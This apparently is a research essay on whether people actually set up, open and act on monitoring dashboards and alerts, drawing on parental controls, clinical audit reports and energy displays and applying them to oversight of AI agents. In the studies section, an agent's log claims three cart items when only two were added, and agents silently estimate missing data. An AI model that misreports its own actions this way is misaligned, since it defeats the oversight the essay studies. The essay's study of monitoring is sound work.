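| March–April 2026, US and Australia | Any control on a child's smartphone | 49% | Disney and TikTok |
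| June 2025, Australia | Controls on apps and platforms | 43% | Snapchat |
| End of 2022 | Supervision of a teenager's Instagram account | Under 10% | Unnamed sources, through the *Washington Post* |
| March 2024, worldwide | A parent's account linked to a teenager's on Snapchat | 0.7% | Snapchat |
| March 2024 | A parent's account linked to a teenager's on Discord | Under 1% | Discord |

The 47% comes from an Ipsos survey that asked on which devices the family had set controls, according to the full report, *Connected and Protected* (2025). A parent who has set one spending limit counts the same as one who has set up everything. Full use must therefore be rarer than 47%, although *Parents are worried about their kids' smartphone use* (Greenfield, 2025) describes these parents as "fully utilizing" the controls. The percentages also pool parents' answers with children's.

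Surveys put use at around half, while company records for Snapchat and Discord put it below 1%. Some of the gap may come from people overstating what they do, but the tools also differ. A web filter on a phone works without further attention, whereas Snapchat's Family Centre mostly shows a parent who the teenager's friends are and whom they are talking to, so the parent has to look at it to learn anything. The parent also has to link two accounts. The tools most like a monitoring dashboard therefore have far fewer users, but these figures don't distinguish the effect of having to link accounts from the effect of having to look.

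Lack of awareness explains only part of this. In the Australian survey, 82% of parents knew about parental controls and 57% didn't use them. Even if all of the unaware 18% were non-users, at least 39% of parents knew about the controls and left them alone. (The survey has an oddity. Gosby also gives figures of 65% for parents of teenagers and 76% for parents of younger children, apparently for use, and these are hard to square with 57% of parents not using controls.)

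Parents' reasons fit the payoff explanation better than the usability one. In a survey by Ipsos (2023), 60% of parents who didn't use such tools said they trusted their children to make good decisions, 29% didn't know about the tools and 13% thought the tools were ineffective. *A third of children ages 7-9 use social media apps* (Mostafavi) reports an older national poll in which two in five parents found monitoring their children's apps too time-consuming. Easier setup wouldn't help those parents much, because monitoring keeps taking time after setup.

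Parents who don't use parental controls may still supervise their children. In the 2026 survey, 68% of families with access to smartphones had at least one household rule about them, while 49% had controls. A rule such as "homework first" needs no setup, and a parent can often see whether the child is following it.

### Setup became faster, but did use rise?

Parent Zone, a British organisation that advises families about digital life, timed the setup work in 2023 and again in 2026. For the second study, *Empowered or overwhelmed?* (2026), a researcher created new accounts for an adult and, where possible, a 13-year-old, mostly on a phone. The researcher then opened every option and recorded each tool and how long it took to find and activate. The work took seven hours in 2023 and three and a half in 2026, even though the number of tools on the same eight platforms rose from 121 to 747.

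Dividing the hours by the number of tools gives a drop from about three and a half minutes per tool to well under 20 seconds, but most of that drop probably comes from how the tools were counted. Platforms often bundle related options under one switch, and in 2026 Parent Zone counted each option in a bundle separately. The 2026 study also covered more services and treated shared account settings differently. Parent Zone says the times can't be compared directly, though it still concludes that activation has become quicker.

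The timings also leave out some of the worst obstacles. To supervise a child's account on X, a parent has to submit formal identification and the child's birth certificate, then wait up to 60 days. The researcher couldn't complete this process, so it isn't in the total. Parent Zone also didn't count the steps for each tool. It timed someone generally familiar with social media working through a list, whereas a parent first has to find out that a setting exists.

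Parents still found the tools confusing after the improvement. Platforms use different names for similar controls, some tools overlap, and parents have no easy way to learn when a tool changes. Of 50 parents who answered an online survey, 68% said they could find the tools most or all of the time, and 59% said their experience had improved. But one described finding the right settings as "trial and error" and asked for a checklist of recommended ones. Several said that unsuitable content still got through. A parent with that experience has finished the setup but now doubts it was worthwhile.

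Use doesn't seem to have risen much as setup became faster. The share of families with smartphone controls was 47% in 2025 and 49% in 2026, but the 2026 survey added Australia, so even this small rise may not be real. Neither survey goes back to 2023, and Parent Zone didn't measure use.

Meta's *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen's Algorithm and More* (2026) claims a larger increase, with the number of American teenagers under supervision on Instagram more than doubling in a year. Meta doesn't give the number, and a doubling from 1% would mean something very different from a doubling from 20%. The same announcement introduced a single invitation that covers Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Meta's virtual-reality service, but this came too late to explain the increase. Growing public worry about teenagers and social media could have contributed to it.

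### When the tool is already on

A company can also remove the setup step by turning a tool on for everyone and letting people switch it off. Instagram's Take a Break reminds users to stop scrolling, and its Quiet Mode silences notifications late at night. When teenagers had to turn these tools on themselves, 1.8% of accounts used Take a Break and 8.7% used Quiet Mode, according to internal documents that jurors saw in August 2026 and that SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* describes. Meta later turned both tools on by default for teenagers.

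Before that change, Meta had publicised the more flattering figure that over 90% of teenagers who turned on the Take a Break reminders kept them on. Ninety percent of 1.8% is about 1.6% of accounts. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that "Most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). If so, the default put reminders in front of many people who didn't want them, and the number of accounts with the setting on doesn't show how many of these people stop scrolling.

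Companies may also have reasons not to make setup easier. Ortutay (2026), in *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*, reports testimony from a former Meta data scientist whose team wanted Take a Break turned on by default for younger teenagers. Management refused because of the effect on how long and how often people used the product. A company that sells AI agents could face a similar conflict, since a prominent dashboard would show customers the agent's mistakes.

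The best evidence on defaults comes from an experiment in Washington, D.C., reported in *Simplification and defaults affect adoption and impact of technology* by Bergman, Lasky-Fink and Rogers. It involved a service that texts parents when their child misses a class, doesn't hand in an assignment or has a course average below 70%. The researchers randomly assigned all 6,976 students at 12 schools to four groups. Parents in one group heard nothing about the service. Parents in the other three got a text message about it, with a different way to join for each group. The table covers parents who probably had a working mobile number.

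| What parents had to do | Number of parents | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Get a password from the school and sign up online | 526 | 0.8% |
| Reply "start" to the text message | 558 | 11.3% |
| Nothing (they could reply "stop" to leave) | 1,790 | 94.8% |

Easier setup increased enrolment from 4 parents out of 526 to 63 out of 558. But 89% of the parents who could enrol by replying with one word still didn't, even though it takes only a few seconds. If they had all decided against the service, far more than 5% of the automatically enrolled parents should have left. Many parents probably never made a decision, so they kept whichever default the school had set. Some may also have taken automatic enrolment as a sign that the school recommended the service.

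Staying enrolled doesn't prove that parents read the alerts, since parents who ignore every alert stay enrolled too. The students' grades are better evidence. In the automatic group, the average grade rose by 0.05 to 0.06 points on a four-point scale, from a base of 1.89, and students failed about 0.2 fewer courses each. So at least some parents must have read the alerts and acted on them.

The other two groups' grades showed no reliable improvement, but this is weak evidence about whether the alerts work. Even if every enrolled family in the reply-by-text group had gained as much as those in the automatic group, the group's average would have risen by less than 0.01 points, because so few families enrolled. A school with such low enrollment could easily conclude that the alerts don't work.

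Bergman and colleagues surveyed 130 education officials, who overestimated enrolment through the website by about 40 percentage points and underestimated automatic enrolment by 29. A manager who sends colleagues a link and a setup guide for a monitoring tool may likewise overestimate how many will set it up.

*The Impact of Default Options for Parent Participation* (Gennetian, Coskun and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from a second trial, of a text-message programme on early language learning. The researchers automatically enrolled some of the 405 mothers in the trial, and 88.7% of that group stayed for the full 26 weeks, compared with about 1% in the control group.

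Both programmes were push tools, which send people information. The Washington schools also had a pull tool, a website where parents could look up attendance, grades and homework, but only about 31% of parents had ever logged in. Automatic enrolment succeeded by sending parents information that most of them had never looked up. An AI dashboard that is on from the start saves people the work of setting it up, but it is more like the website because they still have to open it.

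### What ready-made AI monitoring leaves undone

Some AI tools already do part of the setup. The JetBrains plugin uses automatic instrumentation, so programmers don't have to add tracing code. Microsoft's ready-made monitors come with the metrics and thresholds filled in.

The school service was easier to automate than AI monitoring because someone had already made the difficult decisions. Teachers were already entering attendance and grades, the same alert rules suited every child, and the school knew whom to text. A parent who learns that a child has missed two maths classes also has a fair idea what to do next.

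The furniture shop's new dashboard would have data but few of these other advantages. With the usual threshold of 0.2, its drift alert would still miss the outdated returns policy. The manager might see a working dashboard and assume it would detect wrong promises. A shop that had struggled through the setup would at least know which thresholds it had chosen.

The developer could close part of this gap because it sells the same agent to hundreds of shops, most of which have a returns policy on their website. It could write one check that compares the agent's promises with that policy, and switch it on for every shop. Each shop's owner would still have to decide who receives the warning and whether that person may stop the agent.

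It is harder to tell whether automatic setup has made people look at AI dashboards more often. The 2025 survey of 91 practitioners took place only once, so it can't show a change over time. JetBrains' early figures for its plugin are encouraging, but they can't show how many users would otherwise have opened a separate dashboard. A proper before-and-after comparison needs access logs, which companies rarely publish.

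Even with logs, the choice of statistic could reverse the conclusion. In an invented case, 1,000 shops buy an agent. If they have to install the dashboard themselves, 100 do so and 60 of those open it each month. If it is on from the start, 950 keep it and 110 open it each month. The share of installed dashboards that are opened falls from 60% to about 12%, but the number of shops opening them nearly doubles. Dividing by all 1,000 shops gives a fairer comparison, a rise from 6% to 11%.

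The Washington experiment suggests that such a drop in the first statistic is likely, because the people who get through a difficult setup are mostly those who were already looking. All four parents who signed up online had used the school's website before, compared with 40% of those who replied by text and 31% of those enrolled automatically.

### From parents to paid engineers

Setup should deter engineers less than parents, because engineers have technical skills and are paid for the time it takes. Engineers also usually set up a tool for one system that many people use, while a parent may face dozens of apps for one child. Both differences suggest that simplifying setup would raise use less among engineers than among parents.

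Engineers also need things that a parent doesn't, such as a budget, access to company data and a colleague's approval. If setup includes getting these, a button in the software removes only a small part of it. A developer that switches monitoring on within its own product could avoid more of these steps.

Parents have a stronger personal reason to look, but around a third of British parents say that setting limits online leads to conflict, according to Parent Zone. A teenager can object, find a way round the controls or feel spied on. Programmers don't face that resentment when they read an AI agent's traces. The 60% of parents who don't use the controls and said they trust their children may therefore have no close counterpart at work, though some programmers do trust their agents enough to skip the logs.

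An employer can also tell an engineer to check a dashboard every Monday and give them time to do it. Without that instruction, the engineer may have less reason than any parent to open it.

### A trial with AI customers

A developer that sells one agent to many small businesses could run an experiment like the one in Washington. It would randomly assign new customers to four groups.

1. Customers get a setup guide and install the dashboard themselves.
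2. Customers install it by pressing one button.
3. The dashboard is on from the start, with ready-made monitors.
4. The dashboard is on from the start, and the customer also names someone to check it and gives that person half an hour a week.

The developer should randomise whole businesses, since colleagues would talk to each other. It should count every business in its assigned group, including those that never install anything, and follow them all for at least six months so that early curiosity can wear off.

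The number of businesses needed is manageable. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share that open the dashboard in the sixth month, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each group then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.1 \cdot 0.9 + 0.2 \cdot 0.8)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} \approx 196$$

businesses, or roughly 800 altogether.

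Besides counting visits, the developer should measure whether people catch faults. With the businesses' consent, it could occasionally add test conversations, involving no real customers, to every business's records. Each would contain a known fault, such as a wrong returns period, and the developer would record how long it takes for someone to report it.

If the second and third groups open the dashboard much more than the first and still do so after six months, setup effort was a major barrier. If those two groups have working dashboards but rarely open them, while the fourth group keeps looking, a lack of responsibility is the better explanation. If people in the fourth group open the dashboard every week and still miss the planted faults, the problem is either attention or the display, and the developer would have to vary the display to find out which.

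## Do alerts and prominent displays keep people looking?

Even when a dashboard is on by default, someone still has to open it. A developer can make it harder to overlook with an email, a phone alert or a panel that is always in view. In Wickens's model of attention, an alert immediately makes people more likely to look at a display, but this effect fades if they stop expecting to find anything new. People who respond to an alert in its first week may therefore ignore it by the sixth month.

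### Signing up for a report and reading it

Since 2015, Ontario's health agency has offered nursing-home doctors a confidential report comparing their prescribing with that of other doctors in the province. Doctors have to request the report, and the agency updates it four times a year, according to *Enhancing Quality Care in Ontario Long-Term Care Homes Through Audit and Feedback* (Rich, Greenberg and colleagues, 2019). Figures from an evaluation by Mulhall and colleagues, included in the review by Bucalon and colleagues, seem to strongly favour sending reports to doctors over expecting them to look the reports up. Half of 400 general practitioners viewed the web-based report, while 90% signed up for email delivery.

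But signing up didn't mean reading. Mulhall also worked on three studies that counted how many doctors opened these reports.

- Ivers, Taljaard and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of confidential reports to physicians on their prescribing of antipsychotic medications*, studied the launch. Of 944 eligible doctors, 210 signed up and 132 viewed at least one report.
- McCleary, Desveaux and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement is a necessary condition to test audit and feedback design features*, found that 35% of eligible doctors had signed up by late 2016. Of the 266 they analysed, 76 downloaded that December's report.
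- Daneman, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Nudges to Improve Audit and Feedback Report Opening Among Antibiotic Prescribers*, followed 421 signed-up doctors through three releases in 2020 and early 2021. They found that 59% opened none of the three.

The share of signed-up doctors who read at least one report fell from about 63% at the launch to 41% five years later. Meanwhile the mailing list grew, and by February 2025 half of about 900 eligible doctors had registered, according to Health Quality Ontario's *Long Term Care* page. The fall doesn't prove that individual doctors lost interest, because the first to sign up were probably the keenest and the last study took place during the pandemic. But it does show that a team shouldn't judge an alert by how many people have subscribed to it.

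Only the email notice was pushed to doctors, who had to follow a link and log in to a portal to see any figures. In the trial by Daneman and colleagues, about 43% of doctors never opened the email, 30% opened it but went no further, and 27% reached the report. McCleary and colleagues suspect that the login put doctors off, and note that the agency has since begun emailing the reports themselves. That should help the doctors who opened the email and stopped there, but not those who never opened it.

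Daneman and colleagues also tested whether changing the wording of emails would get more doctors to open their reports. Neither comparing doctors with their peers nor reminding them that reading the report earned credits towards professional certification had a clear effect. Telling doctors whether they had opened their recent reports raised the odds of opening the new one by about 60%. This clearly helped doctors who had opened a report before, but the estimate for those who hadn't was too imprecise to tell whether it helped them. The new wording had no detectable effect on antibiotic prescribing.

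A newer trial found a much larger effect on looking. HealthDay's *Email communications improve clinician engagement with prescription drug monitoring programs* (2026) describes how Sacarny and colleagues emailed American clinicians to point out that they weren't using a prescription-monitoring database, and included a link to help them start. The emails more than tripled use of the database, according to Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Email Reminders Boost Use of Database for Safe Prescribing*, but opioid prescribing didn't change meaningfully during the study. An email can get people to open a tool without meaningfully changing their decisions, so login counts alone would have overstated this trial's success.

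### Displays that are always in view

A household energy display on a kitchen wall is like a dashboard on a second monitor, because people can look at it with almost no effort and don't have to remember to open it. If prominence were enough to keep people looking, they should keep looking at these displays for years.

*Keeping energy visible?* (Hargreaves, Nye and Burgess, 2013) reports interviews with 11 British householders from a 12-month trial of home energy displays. The displays had gradually become "backgrounded" in household routines. People had learned how much electricity they used and felt more confident about it, but beyond a certain point the display didn't motivate them to use less. Some had concluded they could save little more.

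Older studies found the same decline. *Home energy monitors* (van Dam, Bakker and van Hal, 2010) describes a display with figures for separate appliances. Its use fell drastically within two to four weeks, then levelled off. In another study, six households received a power cord that lit up according to the electricity flowing through it, and after two months they compared it to Christmas lights. The decline wasn't universal, since 39% of participants in a third study said they looked at their monitor at least once a day.

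Researchers have measured energy savings more often than how much people look at the displays. The table adds several studies of savings: Houde, Todd and colleagues' *Real-time Feedback and Electricity Consumption*; a household trial reported by Users TCP (2024), an international research programme on energy use; a Dutch trial described in OECD OPSI's *Energy savings achieved with energy consumption managers*; and *Home energy reports deliver real savings* (2026), a review by ACEEE, an American energy-efficiency organisation.

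| Source | What households got | Saving | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houde and colleagues | Real-time feedback | 5.7% of electricity | Significant for up to four weeks |
| van Dam and colleagues | Energy monitor | 7.8% of electricity after four months | Not sustained over 15 months |
| Users TCP | A calculator and optional newsletters | About 1.5% of electricity at peak times | Not significant by the fifth month |
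| OECD OPSI | Display in the living room or kitchen | 2.2% of electricity, 6.9% of gas | Measured over 7 to 18 months |
| ACEEE | Regular reports sent to customers | 0.31–2.29% of electricity | About the same today as when utilities introduced them |

The Dutch result is the best evidence for a permanently visible display, because researchers assigned nearly 1,000 households at random. Parallel trials of a phone app and of an email with a web page, each with over 130,000 households, found no savings. But the tools differed in more than prominence. The wall display showed consumption as it happened, the app showed use from the previous day or earlier, and the email compared a household's advance payments with its actual use. The households may have differed too. *The impact of real-time energy consumption feedback on residential gas and electricity usage* describes offering the display to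 a random half of "participant households", who may have been keener to save than an energy company's ordinary customers. The published saving also covers the whole trial, so savings could have declined during it.

The reports in ACEEE's review had small average effects that seem to have lasted for many years. These averages cover every customer who received a report, including those who threw it away. Each report also contains new figures, unlike a wall display showing the usual evening consumption. In their meta-analysis, *Behavioral, information and monetary interventions to reduce energy consumption*, Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2025) describe the average effect across all such measures as "small to moderate".

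A household can keep saving energy after it stops checking its energy display. Someone who learns that the tumble dryer is expensive to run can hang the washing outside for years without looking at the display again. In one pilot that van Dam and colleagues describe, people used their display less once they understood their consumption, but said they would look again when buying an appliance. Looking less was sensible for them because they had learned what they could from the display.

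This reasoning works less well for AI. A kettle uses the same power every year, but an agent's behaviour can change whenever somebody updates the model, the instructions or a document. A support manager who has learned what normal readings look like still needs to know when they become abnormal. Fading attention therefore probably does more harm at the furniture shop than in a kitchen. The lasting savings in some households are also poor evidence that a wall-mounted AI dashboard would keep working.

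Van Dam and colleagues also report that displays of total consumption can lead people to focus on peaks and neglect appliances that run constantly and use more in the long run. An AI dashboard on a second monitor could have the same effect if a jump in latency lasting two minutes stood out more than a six-week rise in drift.

### When most alerts are false

An alert can solve the problem of an unchanging display by appearing only when something happens. But after many false or unimportant alerts, people tend to ignore new ones or delay answering them, which is called alert fatigue.

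Because faults are rare, even the accurate checker described earlier sent the manager about 12 conversations for every faulty one. The false-alarm rate can make this much better or worse. Suppose the company that sells the shop its agent monitors 10,000 agent runs a day across all its customers, and ten of the runs are faulty. If $p$ is the share of runs that are faulty, $H$ the share of faulty runs that the detector catches and $F$ the share of good runs that it wrongly flags, the share of alerts that are real is

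$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

In 10,000 runs with $p = 0.001$ and $H = 0.9$, the detector catches nine of the ten faults. The number of false alarms depends on $F$, which applies to the 9,990 good runs.

| False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% | 17 hours 25 minutes |
| 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1 hour 35 minutes |

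Even a false-alarm rate of 2% gives the developer 209 alerts a day, of which about one in 23 is real. An employee with two hours a day for this work can read 24 of them and will find one faulty run on average. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same employee can read all 19 alerts, including the nine real ones.

Engineers usually have to accept more missed faults to get fewer false alarms, but this can still help the employee see more of the faults. If the stricter detector catches only 60% of the faults, it sends about 16 alerts. The employee reads them all in 80 minutes and sees six faulty runs, compared with one when using the detector that catches 90%. If the software could rank the more sensitive detector's 209 alerts so that real ones came first, that detector might again be the better choice. An evaluation that measures only how many faults a detector catches will not show which one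 helps the employee see more of them.

Ignoring the alerts can also be reasonable. If an employee's time costs a dollar a minute, as in the earlier dashboard example, reading alerts costs about $116 for every real fault at the higher false-alarm rate and about $11 at the lower one. If catching a fault saves $50 on average, only the second set of alerts is worth reading. Whether people blame limited attention or low payoff, they would therefore expect the employee to stop reading the first set. Someone who has stopped opening alerts can't notice when the engineer fixes the detector, so they may keep ignoring alerts that have become worth reading.

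Few family doctors in Ontario access an online report about their patients, despite regular email alerts. The report, run by the province's cancer agency, lists a doctor's patients who are overdue for screening or need follow-up after an abnormal result. Every month the agency emails about 5,500 registered doctors to say that the data are up to date. *Designing Emails Aimed at Increasing Family Physicians' Use of a Web-Based Audit and Feedback Tool* gives three figures for the share who accessed the report, ranging from 2.4% to 4.1%. *Testing Behavior Change Techniques to Encourage Primary Care Physicians to Access Cancer Screening Audit and Feedback Reports* reports that half of the recipients don't open the email.

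Each email correctly announces new data, so it isn't a false alarm. But doctors get the same email whether or not they have an abnormal result to follow up, so it doesn't help them decide whether to log in. A message saying "your weekly AI monitoring summary is ready" has the same weakness. The three counts don't decline, so they are evidence of steady neglect rather than growing fatigue. Some of the doctors may also have had other ways to track their patients.

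People are more likely to miss a report when it competes with other messages. In *General practice responses to opioid prescribing feedback*, practice staff said that some reports never reached the right person because so much post arrived. One doctor imagined the receptionist wondering, "bin or common room?" That doctor began to notice the reports at about the third or fourth copy, so repeating a message can sometimes help. In *IMPlementing IMProved Asthma self-management as RouTine (IMP2ART) in UK primary care*, a pilot of asthma reports for British practices, most interviewees hadn't studied the reports, and one had put the latest on a to-do list.

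### When no alert comes

A company that worries about false alarms can make its alerts so rare that they miss serious problems. OpenAI lets parents link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Nouveau : contrôles parentaux* (2025) explains that when software detects signs of possible self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the case, and OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert if it finds acute distress. The company said it would rather sometimes raise a false alarm than stay silent. In August 2026, it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and said it was adding notifications about eating disorders.

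Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents. In October 2026, its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, reported in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that testers had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. None of these accounts triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on such topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend on an account's history, not on the severity of what a teenager writes.

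Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the 450 prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number. OpenAI disputed Common Sense Media's assessment, arguing that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It said it checks a parent's identity before linking the accounts, which can take several hours, and has committed to notifying parents within an hour once the accounts are linked. Common Sense Media stood by its findings, answering that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours without an alert.

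The delay might explain some of the missing alerts on new accounts, since "several hours" can mean more than three hours. It might even explain some of the difference between new and older accounts, if testers had linked the older ones earlier. A tester could distinguish between the two explanations by linking a new account, using it only for homework for a week, and then bringing up suicide. The delay would be the better explanation if an alert arrived, and the institute's would be better if none did.

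The system sent two alerts for 251 serious prompts, but it may have missed fewer than 249 emergencies, because several prompts can belong to one conversation and a parent needs only one warning about it. However, the system sent no further alert after either one when more sensitive conversations took place, so a parent who overlooked the first message would not have been warned again.

Whatever the cause, the parents of a teenager on one of those new accounts would have seen no alerts, just like the parents of a happy teenager. The institute warns that this could give parents "false confidence". How much a lack of alerts should reassure them depends on the share of serious problems the alerts catch. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something is seriously wrong. If the alerts catch 90% of serious problems, a week without one lowers that chance to about 1%. If they catch only 10%, it lowers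 the chance to about 9%. A parent who assumes the alerts catch 90% when they really catch 10% underestimates the danger by a factor of about eight, and may put off a conversation that would have revealed the problem. The test didn't measure what real parents do, so this risk is plausible but hasn't been observed.

The furniture shop's drift alert, which does not go off for the outdated returns policy, could mislead the manager in the same way. Without an alert, the manager might at least read a few conversations now and then.

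### Alerts suited to AI dashboards

The Ontario evidence favours putting the finding in the message instead of announcing that a dashboard has new data. For the shop, an email could state how far messages about returns have risen and include two example conversations, which the manager could judge without logging in. *Best practice guidance for antibiotic audit and feedback interventions in primary care*, an expert consensus, recommends that recipients be able to understand their performance and the desired action "within seconds". The guidance concerns doctors' prescribing, but a support manager has about as little time between customers.

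A team should choose the false-alarm rate based on how much time someone has to read alerts. It can also combine alerts that share a cause. If nine faulty runs all quote the old returns policy, one alert with nine examples is quicker to read than nine separate alerts and makes the cause easier to see.

A permanent panel works less well for rare faults because people stop noticing it. It may suit staff who use its figures every day, such as an engineer watching costs, and people who have just received an alert can use it to investigate.

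Because a lack of alerts can be misleading, the software should make clear which faults its alerts cover and whether the alerts are working. A parent who has just linked an account could get a test alert on their phone when protection begins, or a notice that it hasn't begun yet. The shop's message might read "Alerts cover refunds and abusive language, not changes in shop policy". People may soon ignore such a notice if it comes every week, so the best times to send it are at setup and when the coverage changes.

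All of this borrows from doctors, households and parents, so a trial with AI customers would be more convincing. It could follow the setup trial described earlier, but with the dashboard on and a named reader in every business. The developer would randomly give the businesses one of four versions:

1. the dashboard alone;
2. the dashboard with a permanent panel in the support inbox;
3. the dashboard with alerts that wrongly flag 2% of good runs;
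4. the dashboard with alerts that wrongly flag 0.1%.

For a shop with 50 runs a day, that means about one false alarm a day in the third group and one every 20 days in the fourth. The developer would compare how many planted faults people report, and how fast, in the first, sixth and twelfth months. A three-month trial would be too short, because some of the household savings lasted about four months before fading.

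If prominence keeps people looking, the businesses with the panel should report as many faults in the twelfth month as in the first. If alert fatigue is the main danger, the third group should do well at first but later report fewer faults than the fourth. Some of the planted faults should show on the dashboard without triggering an alert. If the businesses with alerts report fewer of those faults than the businesses with the dashboard alone, people are assuming that nothing is wrong when they get no alert.

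## Do better displays and feedback help people catch AI failures?

Someone who opens every alert can still miss a fault, or notice it and do nothing. Logins and opened emails matter only if they lead people to find and correct faults. Two experiments from 2026 measured how well people do this with AI agents. One tested new displays, and the other varied how visible the faults were.

### Three studies of one agent's traces

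*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. The agent's trace lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, with screenshots alongside. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked its work. The agent made errors in one of nine completed attempts to add a pizza to an online cart, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to calculate a family's savings from annual aquarium passes. The aquarium errors were small and easy to miss. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. In the failed pizza order,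 the participant believed the log, but even a careful reader would have been misled because it listed three added items when the cart had gained only two.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Participants used them to judge whether the agent's finished answers were correct.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
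|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan but not how badly the agent carried out one of the steps. The specification directs attention to the result instead, but people took longer with it and went back to the full trace more often.

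The comparison is rough. Each summary had a different set of three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. Each percentage for wrong answers also comes from about two dozen judgements. Participants disagreed about what helped. On average, they liked the full trace least but ranked it best for checking an answer.

The third study tested an interface that kept the full trace and added the specification. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

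Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the old interface and 37 (77%) with the new one. The averages in the paper imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new display didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from participants no longer rejecting right answers.

It did help people catch errors faster, cutting the average time from 4 minutes 31 seconds to 3 minutes 50 seconds. But it also raised average confidence among people who missed an error, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

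The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick if the agent wrongly reported meeting it. At the furniture shop, a wrong promise would likewise get a tick if the checklist were based on the outdated returns policy.

### How much twelve people can show

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these changes as Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

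$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is an average, $s$ is the standard deviation (the typical spread of the results) and the bracket is a correction for small samples. For this comparison, $df$ is the number of observations minus two. With the new interface, people who caught an error took 41.2 seconds less, the spread was 61.7 seconds and there were 26 observations, so

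$$g = 0.968 \times \frac{-41.2}{61.7} \approx -0.65$$

By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, which give the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Measure | $g$ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken when people caught an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time taken on all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
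| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 0.85 | about 0 to 1.88 |

The intervals are very wide, so the new interface could plausibly improve accuracy a lot or reduce it somewhat, and it could save no time. The −0.65 also covers only the errors people caught, and both the errors and the people who caught them may have differed between interfaces. Participants were free to use the web, so many did the task themselves to check the answer, which would hide some of the difference between the displays. A busy support manager would rarely redo the task.

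A larger experiment found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, short checks that a program's output should pass. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 for both.

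Adding a plain-English explanation brought no overall improvement. Low-quality explanations led to worse judgements than good ones, yet they raised confidence from 3.99 with no explanation to 4.25. A dashboard that explains each alert in a sentence could have the same problem if nobody checks the explanations.

### Code that passes its tests

People may catch more AI failures when the fault is obvious. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) compared silent failures with visible ones. They began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much checking. Some had done it deliberately, because the work was unimportant or they were in a hurry. Others realised only afterwards how little they had checked. One said that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it".

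In the main experiment, 36 people with at least basic Python skills used a coding agent to write six small functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one function, silently wrong for another and visibly wrong for the third. The silently wrong code passed the automatic checks, though the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. The visibly wrong code failed the checks, and a comment named the problem. Participants had to get the checks to pass before moving on, so they could hardly ignore a visible failure.

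They fixed 28 of the 71 silent failures with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. People who had fixed the fault were only slightly more confident, so confidence was a weak sign of whether someone had fixed it.

In one task, the function had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent failure.

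| What the participant did | Silent failures, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic test | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more faults without a task-specific check, which makes 28.)

Most of the loss comes between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 cases they only made a general check, such as asking the agent to check its own code. A dashboard that just got these people to look more often might have achieved little, because they needed to know which risks the automatic checks had left out. The researchers suggest displaying those risks, but they haven't tested whether it helps.

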